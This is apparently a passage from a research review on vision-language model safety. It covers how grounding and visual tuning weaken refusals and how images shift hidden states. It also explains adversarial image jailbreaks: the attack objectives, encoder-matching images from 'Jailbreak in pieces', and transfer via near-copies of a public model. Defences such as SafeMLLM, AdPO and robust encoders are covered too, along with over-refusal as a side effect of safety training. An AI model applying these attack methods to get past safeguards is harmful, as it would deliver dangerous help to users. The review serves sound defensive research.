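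The proof treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. A prompt changes the weights of the two components, much as evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. If the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under that component as under the other, three sentences make the odds about even and five make them about 100 to 1 in its favor. With a starting weight of 1 in a million, reaching even odds would take six sentences, so reducing the weight makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

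This result also applies to safety training, so the weakness isn't unique to grounding. But grounding training doesn't target the ill-behaved component at all. In Pi and colleagues' mixture of text and image distributions, giving more weight to the image part need not reduce harmful behaviour.

### Training on one input changes others

The formula for the optimum treats each input separately, as though a model could learn about apples without changing its response to a request for a stolen password. A real model uses the same weights for both, so training that improves a description can also change the probability of refusing an unrelated request.

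The effect of one small training step takes only a few lines to work out. Let g stand for the gradient of a response's log-probability, a list of numbers showing how much the log-probability would change if each weight increased slightly. A DPO step on a grounding pair changes the weights by approximately

λ · (g_better − g_worse)

where λ is a positive number that combines the learning rate, η and the importance DPO gives to the pair. To estimate the effect on any other response, multiply each weight's change by the matching number in that response's gradient and add up the results. For a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request x′, this gives:

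change in log [ π_θ(refuse | x′) / π_θ(comply | x′) ] ≈ λ · (g_refuse − g_comply) · (g_better − g_worse)

The last product is positive if the weight changes that favour the better description also favour refusing, negative if they favour complying, and zero if the two are unrelated. The grounding pair supplies only the second bracket. The first bracket depends on the harmful request and on how the model represents it, neither of which appears in the loss. The objective therefore doesn't determine whether refusals become more or less likely. Compliance would reliably stay at 70% only if the product were zero throughout training, which the method doesn't ensure.

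*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) derives a fuller version of this calculation for multimodal models. It finds that when the worse response is already easy to reject, the part from that response can become disproportionately large and destabilise training. This is relevant to Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, which worked mostly by making worse responses less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) tested DPO on text models and found that the penalty on worse responses also affected behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, mainly later in training.

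How much training on one input changes a model's response to another depends partly on how similar the inputs are. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three text models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then refused more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the training also raised refusals of harmless look-alikes, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, above 20%. In the smallest model, the gradients for the look-alikes were very similar to those for the harmful prompts and remained so throughout training.

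Training on questions about apples and wristwatches could still affect how a model handles harmful requests, because tasks that look unrelated can depend on the same parts of a model. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a text model, some attention heads, which pass information between tokens, contribute to both hallucination and refusal. Adjusting the model to be more truthful also weakened its refusals. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that two methods for reducing hallucination made multimodal models more resistant to jailbreaks. Both studies changed how finished models generate text, and neither used grounding pairs, so they don't settle whether DPO would strengthen or weaken refusals. But together they make it hard to assume that reducing hallucination never affects safety or always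 improves it.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 138 fine-tuned models and found that harmless training data weakened refusals in some but not in others. Even where refusals weakened, a simple classifier could still detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. A model can evidently represent a request as harmful without refusing it, so grounding might help a model interpret a dangerous picture more accurately without making it more likely to refuse.

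Even DPO on pairs chosen for safety can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse such prompts, and the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. DPO can raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one while making both less likely, which shifts probability to some third response. In a simpler test, they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely.

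Razin and colleagues traced the problem to pairs whose two responses the model represents similarly, and removing those pairs largely prevented it. Grounding pairs may also have this similarity when their responses differ in a single detail. In Pi and colleagues' training, however, the better responses kept roughly the same probability, so any displacement was probably mild.

A falling hallucination rate doesn't show whether a model has become more or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Lamparth and colleagues found a related problem when they penalised a text model for long answers. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. They prove that scores on a fixed set of evaluation responses can be identical whether a correction worked or merely moved the problem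 elsewhere. They propose examining what the trained model itself produces and measuring features that the training did not target. For a grounded model, one of those features is how often it complies with harmful requests, measured before and after training.

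## How adding vision weakens a language model's refusals

The penalty in grounding training can preserve refusals only if the starting model already refuses harmful requests. Pi and colleagues started with LLaVA-1.5, whose developers had already tuned its language model, Vicuna, on questions about images. A language model tuned this way often refuses fewer harmful requests than it did before.

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why adding vision weakens a language model's refusals. Visual tuning may undo some of the model's safety training. An image in the prompt may shift the model's internal state away from the region that triggers a refusal. Finally, the model may only weakly link the content of images to what it learned from text to treat as harmful. All three could be true of the same model, but only the third gives a clear reason to expect grounding training to help.

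### Two models built on Llama-2

*MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 multimodal models, 4 proprietary and 17 open, on 32 tasks covering truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy. Some tasks place the risk in the image. Others need only text, and *MultiTrust* added relevant or irrelevant images to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The models are now old, but two comparisons help distinguish between the explanations.

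One comparison is between MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which both contain Llama-2, a language model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. MiniGPT-4's developers left Llama-2's weights frozen, while mPLUG-Owl2's developers tuned them further. The researchers turned jailbreak prompts written for text models into screenshots, and also tested whether the models could identify risks in ordinary pictures.

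| | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests shown as screenshots | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| Attack success rate on those requests | 1.5% | 34.5% |
| Refused to describe pornographic or violent images | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Identified objects correctly | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Identified risks correctly | 42.9% | 81.0% |

mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at identifying risks but refused far less often, so poor perception can't explain its low refusal rate. The two models also differ in their vision encoders and training data, which means that the tuning of Llama-2 may not account for the whole gap.

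Freezing the language model did not fully protect MiniGPT-4 either. A privacy task tested whether models would reveal personal information from earlier in a conversation. MiniGPT-4 refused 100% of requests with text alone, 67% with an irrelevant image and 24% with a relevant one. LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, refused 51%, 26% and 1.5%. MiniGPT-4 had the same weights in all three conditions, so forgetting can't explain why it refused less often when given an image.

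### Forgetting during visual tuning

The simplest test for forgetting is to give a language model the same written requests, without images, before and after visual tuning. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) did this with harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark and with XSTest, which mixes harmful questions, such as how to shoot a person, with harmless look-alikes, such as how to shoot a photo.

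| | AdvBench, harmful: answered | XSTest, harmful: answered | XSTest, harmless: answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on it | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, retrained on cleaned data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

After visual tuning, the models answered more requests of every kind, including the harmless ones that the original language models had wrongly refused.

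Unsafe samples in the training data caused some of the weakening. A safety classifier flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's data, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. The cleaned model in the table was trained without them but still answered more harmful requests than Vicuna. Pi and colleagues drew partly on the same data, so some flagged samples could have entered their grounding pairs. They also trained with LoRA, which seemed to make models more sensitive to such samples. On AdvBench, the LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 10.6% of harmful requests when trained on the original data and 6.0% when trained on the cleaned data.

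In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered both the text and the images in LLaVA's data before training Llama-2-Chat on it. The attack success rate on text-only requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, although the model's other language abilities barely changed. The rate was 96.2% on requests with images.

The researchers also looked for where in the model the damage occurred. Earlier work had identified layers 6 to 14 of the language model as especially important for refusing. Freezing these layers during visual tuning preserved more of the model's refusals. Freezing layers 15 to 31 did not prevent the decline, even though tuning had changed those layers more. However, freezing layers 6 to 14 helped mainly with text and only modestly with images, which suggests that much of the original safety training never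 covered images.

How much of its safety training a model forgets seems to vary widely. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang et al., 2025) cites two studies that found only minimal loss of safety in the tuned language model. The starting model probably matters, since Llama-2-Chat had more safety training to lose than Vicuna. The benchmarks and judges also differed between studies.

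If forgetting is the main cause, grounding training has no obvious way to restore refusals, because its pairs contain ordinary questions about images, much like the data that weakened the refusals. It might weaken them further, but another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the extra damage could be small. When they trained their adapted model on 46,000 more multimodal conversations, its internal states in response to harmful text requests hardly changed, whereas safety training changed them substantially. However, the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, and similar internal states don't guarantee similar refusal rates.

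### The internal state when an image is present

Just before a multimodal model starts its answer, each layer of its language model holds a vector, called the hidden state, for the last token of the input. This vector reflects the whole input, including any image, and strongly affects whether the answer begins with a refusal. Safety training on text teaches the model to refuse when the hidden state falls in certain regions. An image could move the hidden state out of those regions without any change to the model's weights.

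Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested this with 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless picture that was not needed to answer it. They then varied only the picture.

| Input to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| Request with the original picture | 61.5% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9% |
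| Request with a picture degraded by noise | 57.2% |
| Request with a written caption instead of the picture | 5.5% |
| Request alone | 1.9% |

The blank image weakened the model's refusals almost as much as the real picture did, while the caption had very little effect. In a plot of the hidden states, inputs with any kind of image formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs. Adding a picture had a smaller effect on a set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, raising the rate of unsafe responses from 12.7% to 21.5%.

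Zou and colleagues measured the direction of the shift, because two separate clusters don't by themselves explain why the model refuses less. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. It was about 90% accurate on text but only about 65% accurate when they trained and tested it on inputs with images. When they trained it on text and applied it to inputs with images, it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests "safe". The image had moved the hidden state strongly in the "safe" direction in successful attacks, but much less in failed ones.

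Part of this gap may date from the training of the projector. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, compared a handful of models and found a correlation of 0.71 between the rate of unsafe responses and the distance between image and text representations. The distance was already present after the projector's training and mostly persisted through later tuning. With so few models, the correlation is weak evidence, but the researchers also tried to reduce the distance directly. They added a term to the projector's training loss:

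L = L_caption + α · (average squared distance between image vectors and text vectors)

L_caption is the ordinary loss for predicting captions, and α sets the weight of the new term. The change lowered LLaVA-1.5's unsafe rate by up to 16.3% without any safety data.

### Subtracting the shift

If the image moves the hidden state in a known direction, it should be possible to move it back while the model is running. Liu, Shang and colleagues estimate the movement by comparing the state for the text alone with the state for the same text and a meaningless image:

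h_corrected = h_image + α · (h_text − h_meaningless)

Here h_image is the state for the actual input, and α sets the strength of the correction. The method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the model's LLaVA-Bench score fell only from 79.2 to 77.3.

Zou and colleagues remove only the part of the shift that is related to safety, so that the rest of the visual information remains. Their method, ShiftDC, replaces the image with a caption and records the difference m between the two hidden states. It also uses a direction s, which runs from the average state for unsafe text to the average state for safe text. The correction is:

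h_corrected = h_image − [(m · s) / (s · s)] · s

For example, suppose s is (2, 0) and m is (3, 4). Then m · s is 6 and s · s is 4, so the method subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0), or (3, 0). The rest of the shift, (0, 4), remains.

ShiftDC lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7% on typographic images from MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Without ShiftDC, the rate was 49.2% for the same requests as text and 45.4% with generated pictures of the subject, so not every image made the model less safe. ShiftDC barely changed the MM-Vet score, which fell from 30.5 to 30.4.

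A larger comparison makes these corrections look less dependable. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested several of them at three layers in each of five models. They selected requests that the model refused as text and then added jailbreak images. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, subtracting the average image shift raised the refusal rate from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 15.9%, so the improvement depended on the shift's direction. But no correction was best for every model family. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a written instruction to ignore the image worked better than any of the vector corrections.

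The size of the improvement also depended heavily on how the researchers counted refusals. Their main measure checked for standard refusal phrases at the start of the response, and by that measure subtracting the image shift raised refusals by 41 percentage points on average. They also used a language model as a judge, which counted softer refusals and deflections too. By that count, the models refused 81% to 95% of the requests with images before the shift was subtracted, and subtracting it added only 8 points. Zou and colleagues also counted refusals by keyword, so their figures may have the same weakness.

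### A shift that can go either way

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that adding a blank image makes some models stricter and others more lenient, whereas early studies had suggested that images generally make models more permissive. They added the image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models, running those that can reason before answering both with and without reasoning, which gave 22 settings. The image made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly more lenient in 7. Refusals of the harmless requests rose from 40% to 74% in Qwen3-VL-2B, and refusals of the harmful requests fell from 62% to 29% in the version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on cleaned data.

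Testing both kinds of request makes it possible to distinguish a model that can no longer recognise harm from one that recognises it but is less willing to refuse. The researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

separation = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher separation means the model's refusals better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A higher threshold means the model refuses less overall.

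For the LLaVA model, the blank image raised the threshold from 0.25 to 1.10 but left the separation at about 1.1. The model was as good as before at refusing harmful requests more often than harmless ones, but it refused far fewer of both. Applying the same formulas to the XSTest results of Zong and colleagues shows a similar pattern for visual tuning. From Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the separation stays at about 2.0 and the threshold rises from −0.33 to 0.36. In these two cases, the model seems to have become less inclined to refuse without losing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

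Ordinary photographs had much the same effect as blank images, while filler text of the same length usually did not. In most settings the image came after the request, so it could not have changed how the model processed the request's tokens and must have acted later, as the model prepared and wrote its answer. When the researchers stopped later tokens from using the image tokens in the model MiMo-VL, refusals of harmful requests recovered from 68% to 96%, slightly above the text-only rate of 94%. Researchers do not yet know why some models become stricter and others more lenient.

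This explanation gives no clear reason to expect grounding training to help. Grounding pairs rarely contrast a refusal with an answer, so they don't directly correct the refusal threshold. Grounding training might even enlarge the shift. If a model learns to rely more on image tokens, an image's presence could affect it more, making lenient models more lenient and strict ones stricter.

### A weak link between seeing and refusing

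A blank image contains nothing harmful to recognise, but other images contain the dangerous part of the request, as when someone shows a picture of a bomb and asks how to make "this product". The model must then identify the object and treat it as it would the word "bomb".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested this step in 10 models with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters. They paired harmful images with a neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. Across the models, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the image depicted the harmful subject, and from 62% to 100% when it contained the harmful request as written words. InternVL3.5-8B refused 58% of the time with pictures and 89% with words. Part of the difference may be reasonable, because written words state the harmful intention more explicitly than a picture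 can.

The researchers then looked for individual neurons that cause refusals. They replaced a neuron's activity with its average on safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons in each model, and disabling them reduced refusals of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. For harmful images, they found at most nine in any model, and disabling these had no consistent effect on new requests. Refusals of harmful images may depend on many neurons together, which a search for individual ones would miss.

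Images and refusals are still linked, though weakly. Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals of harmful pictures paired with the neutral request, by 20 points on average, so some visual information reaches the mechanism the models learned from text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) likewise reports that the internal refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B depends on the harmful content the model detects in the image.

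Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the text, not the image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues dispute this because a blank image alone can change the refusal rate. The choice of requests may explain much of the disagreement. Models refused the 472 harmful requests in the earlier study very consistently as text, which left little room for an image to make them stricter and made borderline changes harder to see. The two findings are also partly compatible, since an image's presence can affect refusals even if its content has little influence.

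ECSO is a defence that replaces the image with a caption when the model's first response seems unsafe. In tests by Zou and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 62.4% to 9.7% on one set of typographic images. The model could refuse most of these requests once it received their content as ordinary text.

Grounding training could plausibly help here. If it makes the response depend more on what a picture shows, a picture of a bomb may trigger the same refusal as the word "bomb". More accurate image descriptions would also help defences that rely on captions. But mPLUG-Owl2 recognised most risks and still refused few harmful requests, and visual tuning may already have weakened the safety training that refusals depend on.

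## Images optimised to produce harmful responses, and training against them

A blank image can change how often a model refuses, even though nobody designed it to. An attacker who can calculate an image's effect on the model has far more control, and can adjust the pixels to make a chosen response likely. Grounding pairs offer no obvious protection against these optimised images, because they train the response to agree with the vision encoder's output, which is what the attacker changes.

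### The attacker's objective

The attacker chooses a response y, such as the opening of a helpful answer to a harmful request q, and looks for the altered image I′ that makes it most likely:

maximise over I′: log p(y | I′, q), subject to |I′ⱼ − Iⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

I is the original image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). If ε is 16/255, no value may change by more than 16 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, so the image still looks much the same. This limit matters to an attacker who wants someone else to load the image without noticing anything odd. A user who attacks a model directly can drop the limit and upload an image that looks like static.

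The response y is often only a few words long. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that once a model has begun a harmful response, it continues on its own.

Pixels suit this search because they are nearly continuous. The model computes its answer from them by ordinary arithmetic, so an attacker with the weights can calculate whether slightly brightening each value would make y more or less likely, then nudge all the values at once in the directions that make it more likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that each nudge adds only 0.0001 to the log-probability of y. If the effects simply add up, 150,528 nudges add about 15, which multiplies the probability of y by more than 3 million, enough to raise it from one in ten million to about one in three.

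Text can't be adjusted in small steps the way an image can. The gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of replacing one token with another, so the attacker has to try many replacements. There are also fewer possible texts than images. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, calculated that an image taking up 32 tokens in the model MiniGPT-4 has about 10^362,507 possible versions, compared with at most 10^128 for 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000.

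### What the 2023 attacks achieved

Carlini and colleagues first tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna. Neither got it to produce toxic words more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases on a smaller model, GPT-2, and used brute-force search to confirm that each had a working input. The better attack solved only 11% of these, or 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens, so the attacks' failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was safe.

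The image attacks succeeded every time on all the open multimodal models the researchers targeted, including LLaVA and two versions of MiniGPT-4. LLaVA required the smallest change to the image, about a third of that required for the next most vulnerable model. The researchers only checked whether the output contained particular toxic words, so their results show that an attacker can control what a model writes, but not that the models gave dangerous help.

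Qi and colleagues came closer to testing that. They optimised a single image to make MiniGPT-4 produce 66 insulting sentences about two social groups and humanity in general. They paired the image with 40 harmful instructions not used in the optimisation, and read the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Type of instruction | Ordinary image | Optimised, ε = 16/255 | Optimised, no limit | Optimised text instead |
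|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 58.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence or crime | 50.1 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Hostility to humanity | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

None of the 66 sentences gave instructions for a crime, yet the image made the model much more willing to write such instructions. However, MiniGPT-4 already gave harmful answers to half of the requests about violence or crime when shown an ordinary picture. A version of LLaVA built on Llama-2, which had much stronger safety training, started with a lower rate of harmful answers but was also vulnerable. On a benchmark of prompts that invite toxic continuations, an optimised image raised its share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 52.3%.

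The text attack in the last column took about 12 times as much computation and mostly did worse. Qi and colleagues did not claim that this would always hold, since better ways of searching through text might close the gap, and Carlini and colleagues predicted that stronger text attacks would appear. Such attacks did appear, and images were no longer clearly easier to exploit than text on the six multimodal models tested in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025). An image attack from *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 59% for GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to the request, and 81% for AutoDAN, another text attack.

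Optimised images can do more than defeat refusals. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey, Ong and colleagues made images that force a model to behave in a chosen way whatever the user types. One behaviour was repeating the user's words inside a fixed template, which could leak a private conversation if the model's output goes to another program. These images, optimised from five randomly chosen photographs, worked 90% of the time on average. When the researchers optimised a patch to work anywhere in the picture, readable fragments of the intended output, such as "malware" and "download", sometimes appeared in it.

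All of these attacks need the weights of the whole model. Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, in *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), needed only the vision encoder, which is often public. They chose a target picture, for instance one showing something dangerous or containing written words, and looked for a harmless-looking image that the encoder represents in nearly the same way. In outline:

minimise over I′: distance between E(I′) and E(target)

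E is the encoder. The attacker then adds a vague written request that refers to the image. The image looks innocent to a person, but the language model receives vectors that represent something else.

Visual grounding does not by itself prevent the same attack, because a well-grounded model answers from the vectors it receives and would faithfully describe the hidden target. Whether the model then refuses depends on how strongly it associates dangerous visual content with refusal, and that association is weak in many models.

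### Transfer to models with hidden weights

An attacker without the target model's weights depends on transfer, where an image optimised on one model also works on another. Optimised images often transfer between image classifiers, and optimised text has transferred between language models, so early researchers expected optimised images to transfer between multimodal models too.

Early results suggested that images optimised against one model could also work on others. Qi and colleagues tested images made for one model on two others. An image made for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic outputs from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which is also built on Vicuna, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in the LLaVA model built on Llama-2. For each pair of models, they reported the result for the strongest of four images. Niu and colleagues also reported strong transfer to four open models, including LLaVA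 and mPLUG-Owl2.

The largest test, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite. It used more than 40 open models, including 18 that the researchers built so that they could vary one factor at a time. A judge model scored how far each response was both harmful and useful to the person asking, which is a stricter standard than toxicity.

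Every optimised image worked on the model it was made for, and the attack succeeded about as quickly on models with safety training as on those without it. But hardly any image worked on another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. Optimising an image against eight models at once was no harder than optimising one against a single model. That image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

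The images transferred only between very similar models. Among models that started from identical weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image made for one raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made for. More training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image made for a model after one pass through the data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. An image made for a model whose projector and language model had trained together did not transfer at all to an otherwise identical model whose projector had trained first.

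However, the attack became strong again when the image was optimised against eight near-copies of the target model. The score rose almost to its maximum, except when the target was the near-copy with a different training order.

This matters for grounded models because developers often make them by training a public model a little further, as Pi and colleagues did with LLaVA-1.5. If a company kept such a model secret, an attacker could still optimise an image on the public original, and perhaps also on several variants that the attacker had trained from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test preference training, but their results suggest that secrecy would protect such a model much less than one trained independently.

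Schaeffer and colleagues also stress that transferable image attacks may still exist. They tried one family of attacks, which targets the model's final answer. An image aimed at the encoder, like those in *Jailbreak in pieces*, should in principle affect any model that uses the same encoder, because every such model has been trained to use the same vectors. Schaeffer's team also points to differences between their set-up and earlier work that reported transfer. In 2026, Jain and colleagues still listed transfer among the ways to attack a model with hidden weights.

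### Why random noise is not adversarial training

Bootstrapped Preference Optimization also disturbs images, which might suggest that it toughens a model against optimised ones. The standard defence, adversarial training, is a different procedure. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, give its usual definition:

minimise over θ: E [ maximum over |x′ − x| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

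Here f_θ is the model, x is a clean image, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. The inner maximum finds the altered image x′ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer step trains the model to give the correct answer to that image. Training repeats this search as the model improves, to find new weaknesses.

Pi and colleagues did neither of these things. They used random noise, and only to produce the worse responses. Training used the clean image, so the model was never trained to give a good answer to a disturbed one.

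Even if it did, random noise would prepare the model poorly for these attacks. In the example above, 150,528 nudges that all pushed the same way multiplied the probability of the harmful response by more than 3 million. If the nudges had random directions, most would cancel out. The typical total would be √150,528 × 0.0001, or about 0.04, which changes the probability by about 4%. A model can therefore barely respond to random noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker who chooses the direction of each nudge.

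Some later grounding methods, such as *mDPO*, do keep a degraded image in the loss. But they train the model to assign the good response a lower probability when the image is degraded, whereas in adversarial training the model learns to give the same response despite the change.

### Adversarial tuning of the language model

SafeMLLM, a method by Yin, Cao and colleagues, applies adversarial training directly to refusals. It trains the projector and the language model through small added weights and leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

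Each round has two steps. In the first, the model stays fixed while the method searches for the most damaging disturbance. Searching through pixels would be slow, so it optimises a few vectors in the language model's input space, placing some before the harmful request, where an image would go, and some after it. These vectors make the model more likely to begin with something like "Sure, here is" and less likely to begin with a refusal. In the second step, the vectors stay fixed and the model learns to refuse despite them:

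L = − log p(refuse | P, x) − λ log σ( log p(refuse | P, x) − log p(comply | P, x) ) + L_utility

P is the set of optimised vectors, x is the harmful request and λ weights the middle term. That term is essentially a safety pair under the worst conditions the method could find, with a refusal as the better response and the start of a compliant answer as the worse one. L_utility is the ordinary training loss on harmless questions about images.

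The researchers attacked the models again after this training, with full access to the new weights. The table gives attack success rates averaged over six models.

| Attack | Before | After SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image (Niu and colleagues) | 64.0% | 1.5% |
| Optimised image (Qi and colleagues) | 35.8% | 0.4% |
| Optimised text (GCG) | 59.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten text (AutoDAN) | 81.2% | 0.2% |

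It also brought the success rate of typographic images close to zero, although it never trained on any.

Ordinary safety training did much worse against optimised images. Yin, Cao and colleagues tested the LLaVA models that Zong and colleagues had fine-tuned on examples of safe responses. After this fine-tuning, the attack by Niu and colleagues succeeded more often on the smaller model (88% of requests, up from 75%) and less often on the larger one (36%, down from 59%). Adversarially training the language model alone, before connecting it to the encoder, helped more, but attacks still succeeded on average 20% of the time with one method and 32% with another.

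Training took only about four hours on a single high-end GPU, with 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless examples. Optimising real images instead of a few vectors made each round about four times slower for LLaVA-7B and nearly seven times slower for LLaVA-13B, with almost no gain in safety.

The bigger risk was over-refusal. Without L_utility, the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 refused so often that it scored 2.1 out of 10 for helpfulness on ordinary questions, compared with 6.8 for the full method. InstructBLIP scored 2.0 without L_utility. With L_utility, ordinary conversation suffered little, but the test questions were all plainly harmless ones about pictures. The test didn't measure how the models handle innocent requests that sound dangerous, where over-refusal is most likely.

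The near-zero success rates may also overstate how well the defence works, because the image attack by Niu and colleagues ran for only 100 steps in these tests. An attacker could run it for far longer or design it to get past the defence.

### Preference optimisation against altered images

AdPO has the most in common with grounding training. Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, treat adversarial training as a preference problem. They alter a picture so that the encoder's output moves as far as possible from its original value, and ask the model to describe both versions. The description of the clean picture becomes the better response and the description of the altered one becomes the worse response. So far this closely resembles the way Pi and colleagues used noise. The difference is that the altered image I* stays in the loss:

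L = − log σ( η log [π_θ(r_w | I, q) / π₀(r_w | I, q)] − η log [π_θ(r_l | I*, q) / π₀(r_l | I*, q)] ) + λ L_adv

The first part makes the good description more likely for the clean picture and the bad one less likely for the altered picture. L_adv directly raises the probability of the good description for the altered picture, because the first part doesn't teach the model what to write in place of the bad one.

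AdPO changes only the image encoder's weights. To save computation, Liu, Gui and colleagues trained the encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters, then moved it into LLaVA-1.5-7B without further training. On questions about ordinary pictures, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.6%. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, accuracy was 37.6%, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers also tried to force five specific false sentences into the model's descriptions. They succeeded in all 100 attempts with the original encoder and in none with AdPO's.

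The defence is weakest when the attacker wants a false answer that is close to the truth. In one failure, an altered picture made the model call a frisbee a plate. Because the two are similar, the attacker had to move the vectors only a short way.

### Encoders trained to be robust from the start

Malik and colleagues argue that brief adversarial training can't make CLIP very robust without damaging what it has already learned. They used larger encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on billions of web images, and then trained LLaVA's projector and language model to work with them.

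They measured captions with CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches ones people wrote. Under attack at 4/255, the larger of their two encoders scored 76.6, compared with 3.6 for the original CLIP encoder and 35.1 for FARE, an earlier method that fine-tunes CLIP to give altered and clean images similar vectors.

The defence reduced performance on ordinary pictures more than AdPO did. The caption score fell from 126.5 to 110.4, and accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 44.1% to 24.3%. The score on POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, fell from 86.3 to 82.9, so the defence made the model hallucinate slightly more even without an attack. Natural disturbances could also hurt performance. The caption score fell by 57% from light to heavy fog, compared with 14% for CLIP.

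A model that used both the robust encoder and CLIP was still vulnerable, because the attacker only had to fool CLIP. It described clean pictures almost as well as the original, but under a somewhat weaker attack at 4/255 its caption score was 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone.

### Robust descriptions and robust refusals

A robust encoder keeps the model's representation of an image stable, which is different from keeping its refusals stable. An appendix to the AdPO paper allows a comparison of the two. In it, Liu, Gui and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the 40 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues, using clean and optimised images and several encoders.

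| Encoder | Caption score, clean | Caption score, attacked | Harmful answers, clean image | Harmful answers, optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 14 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
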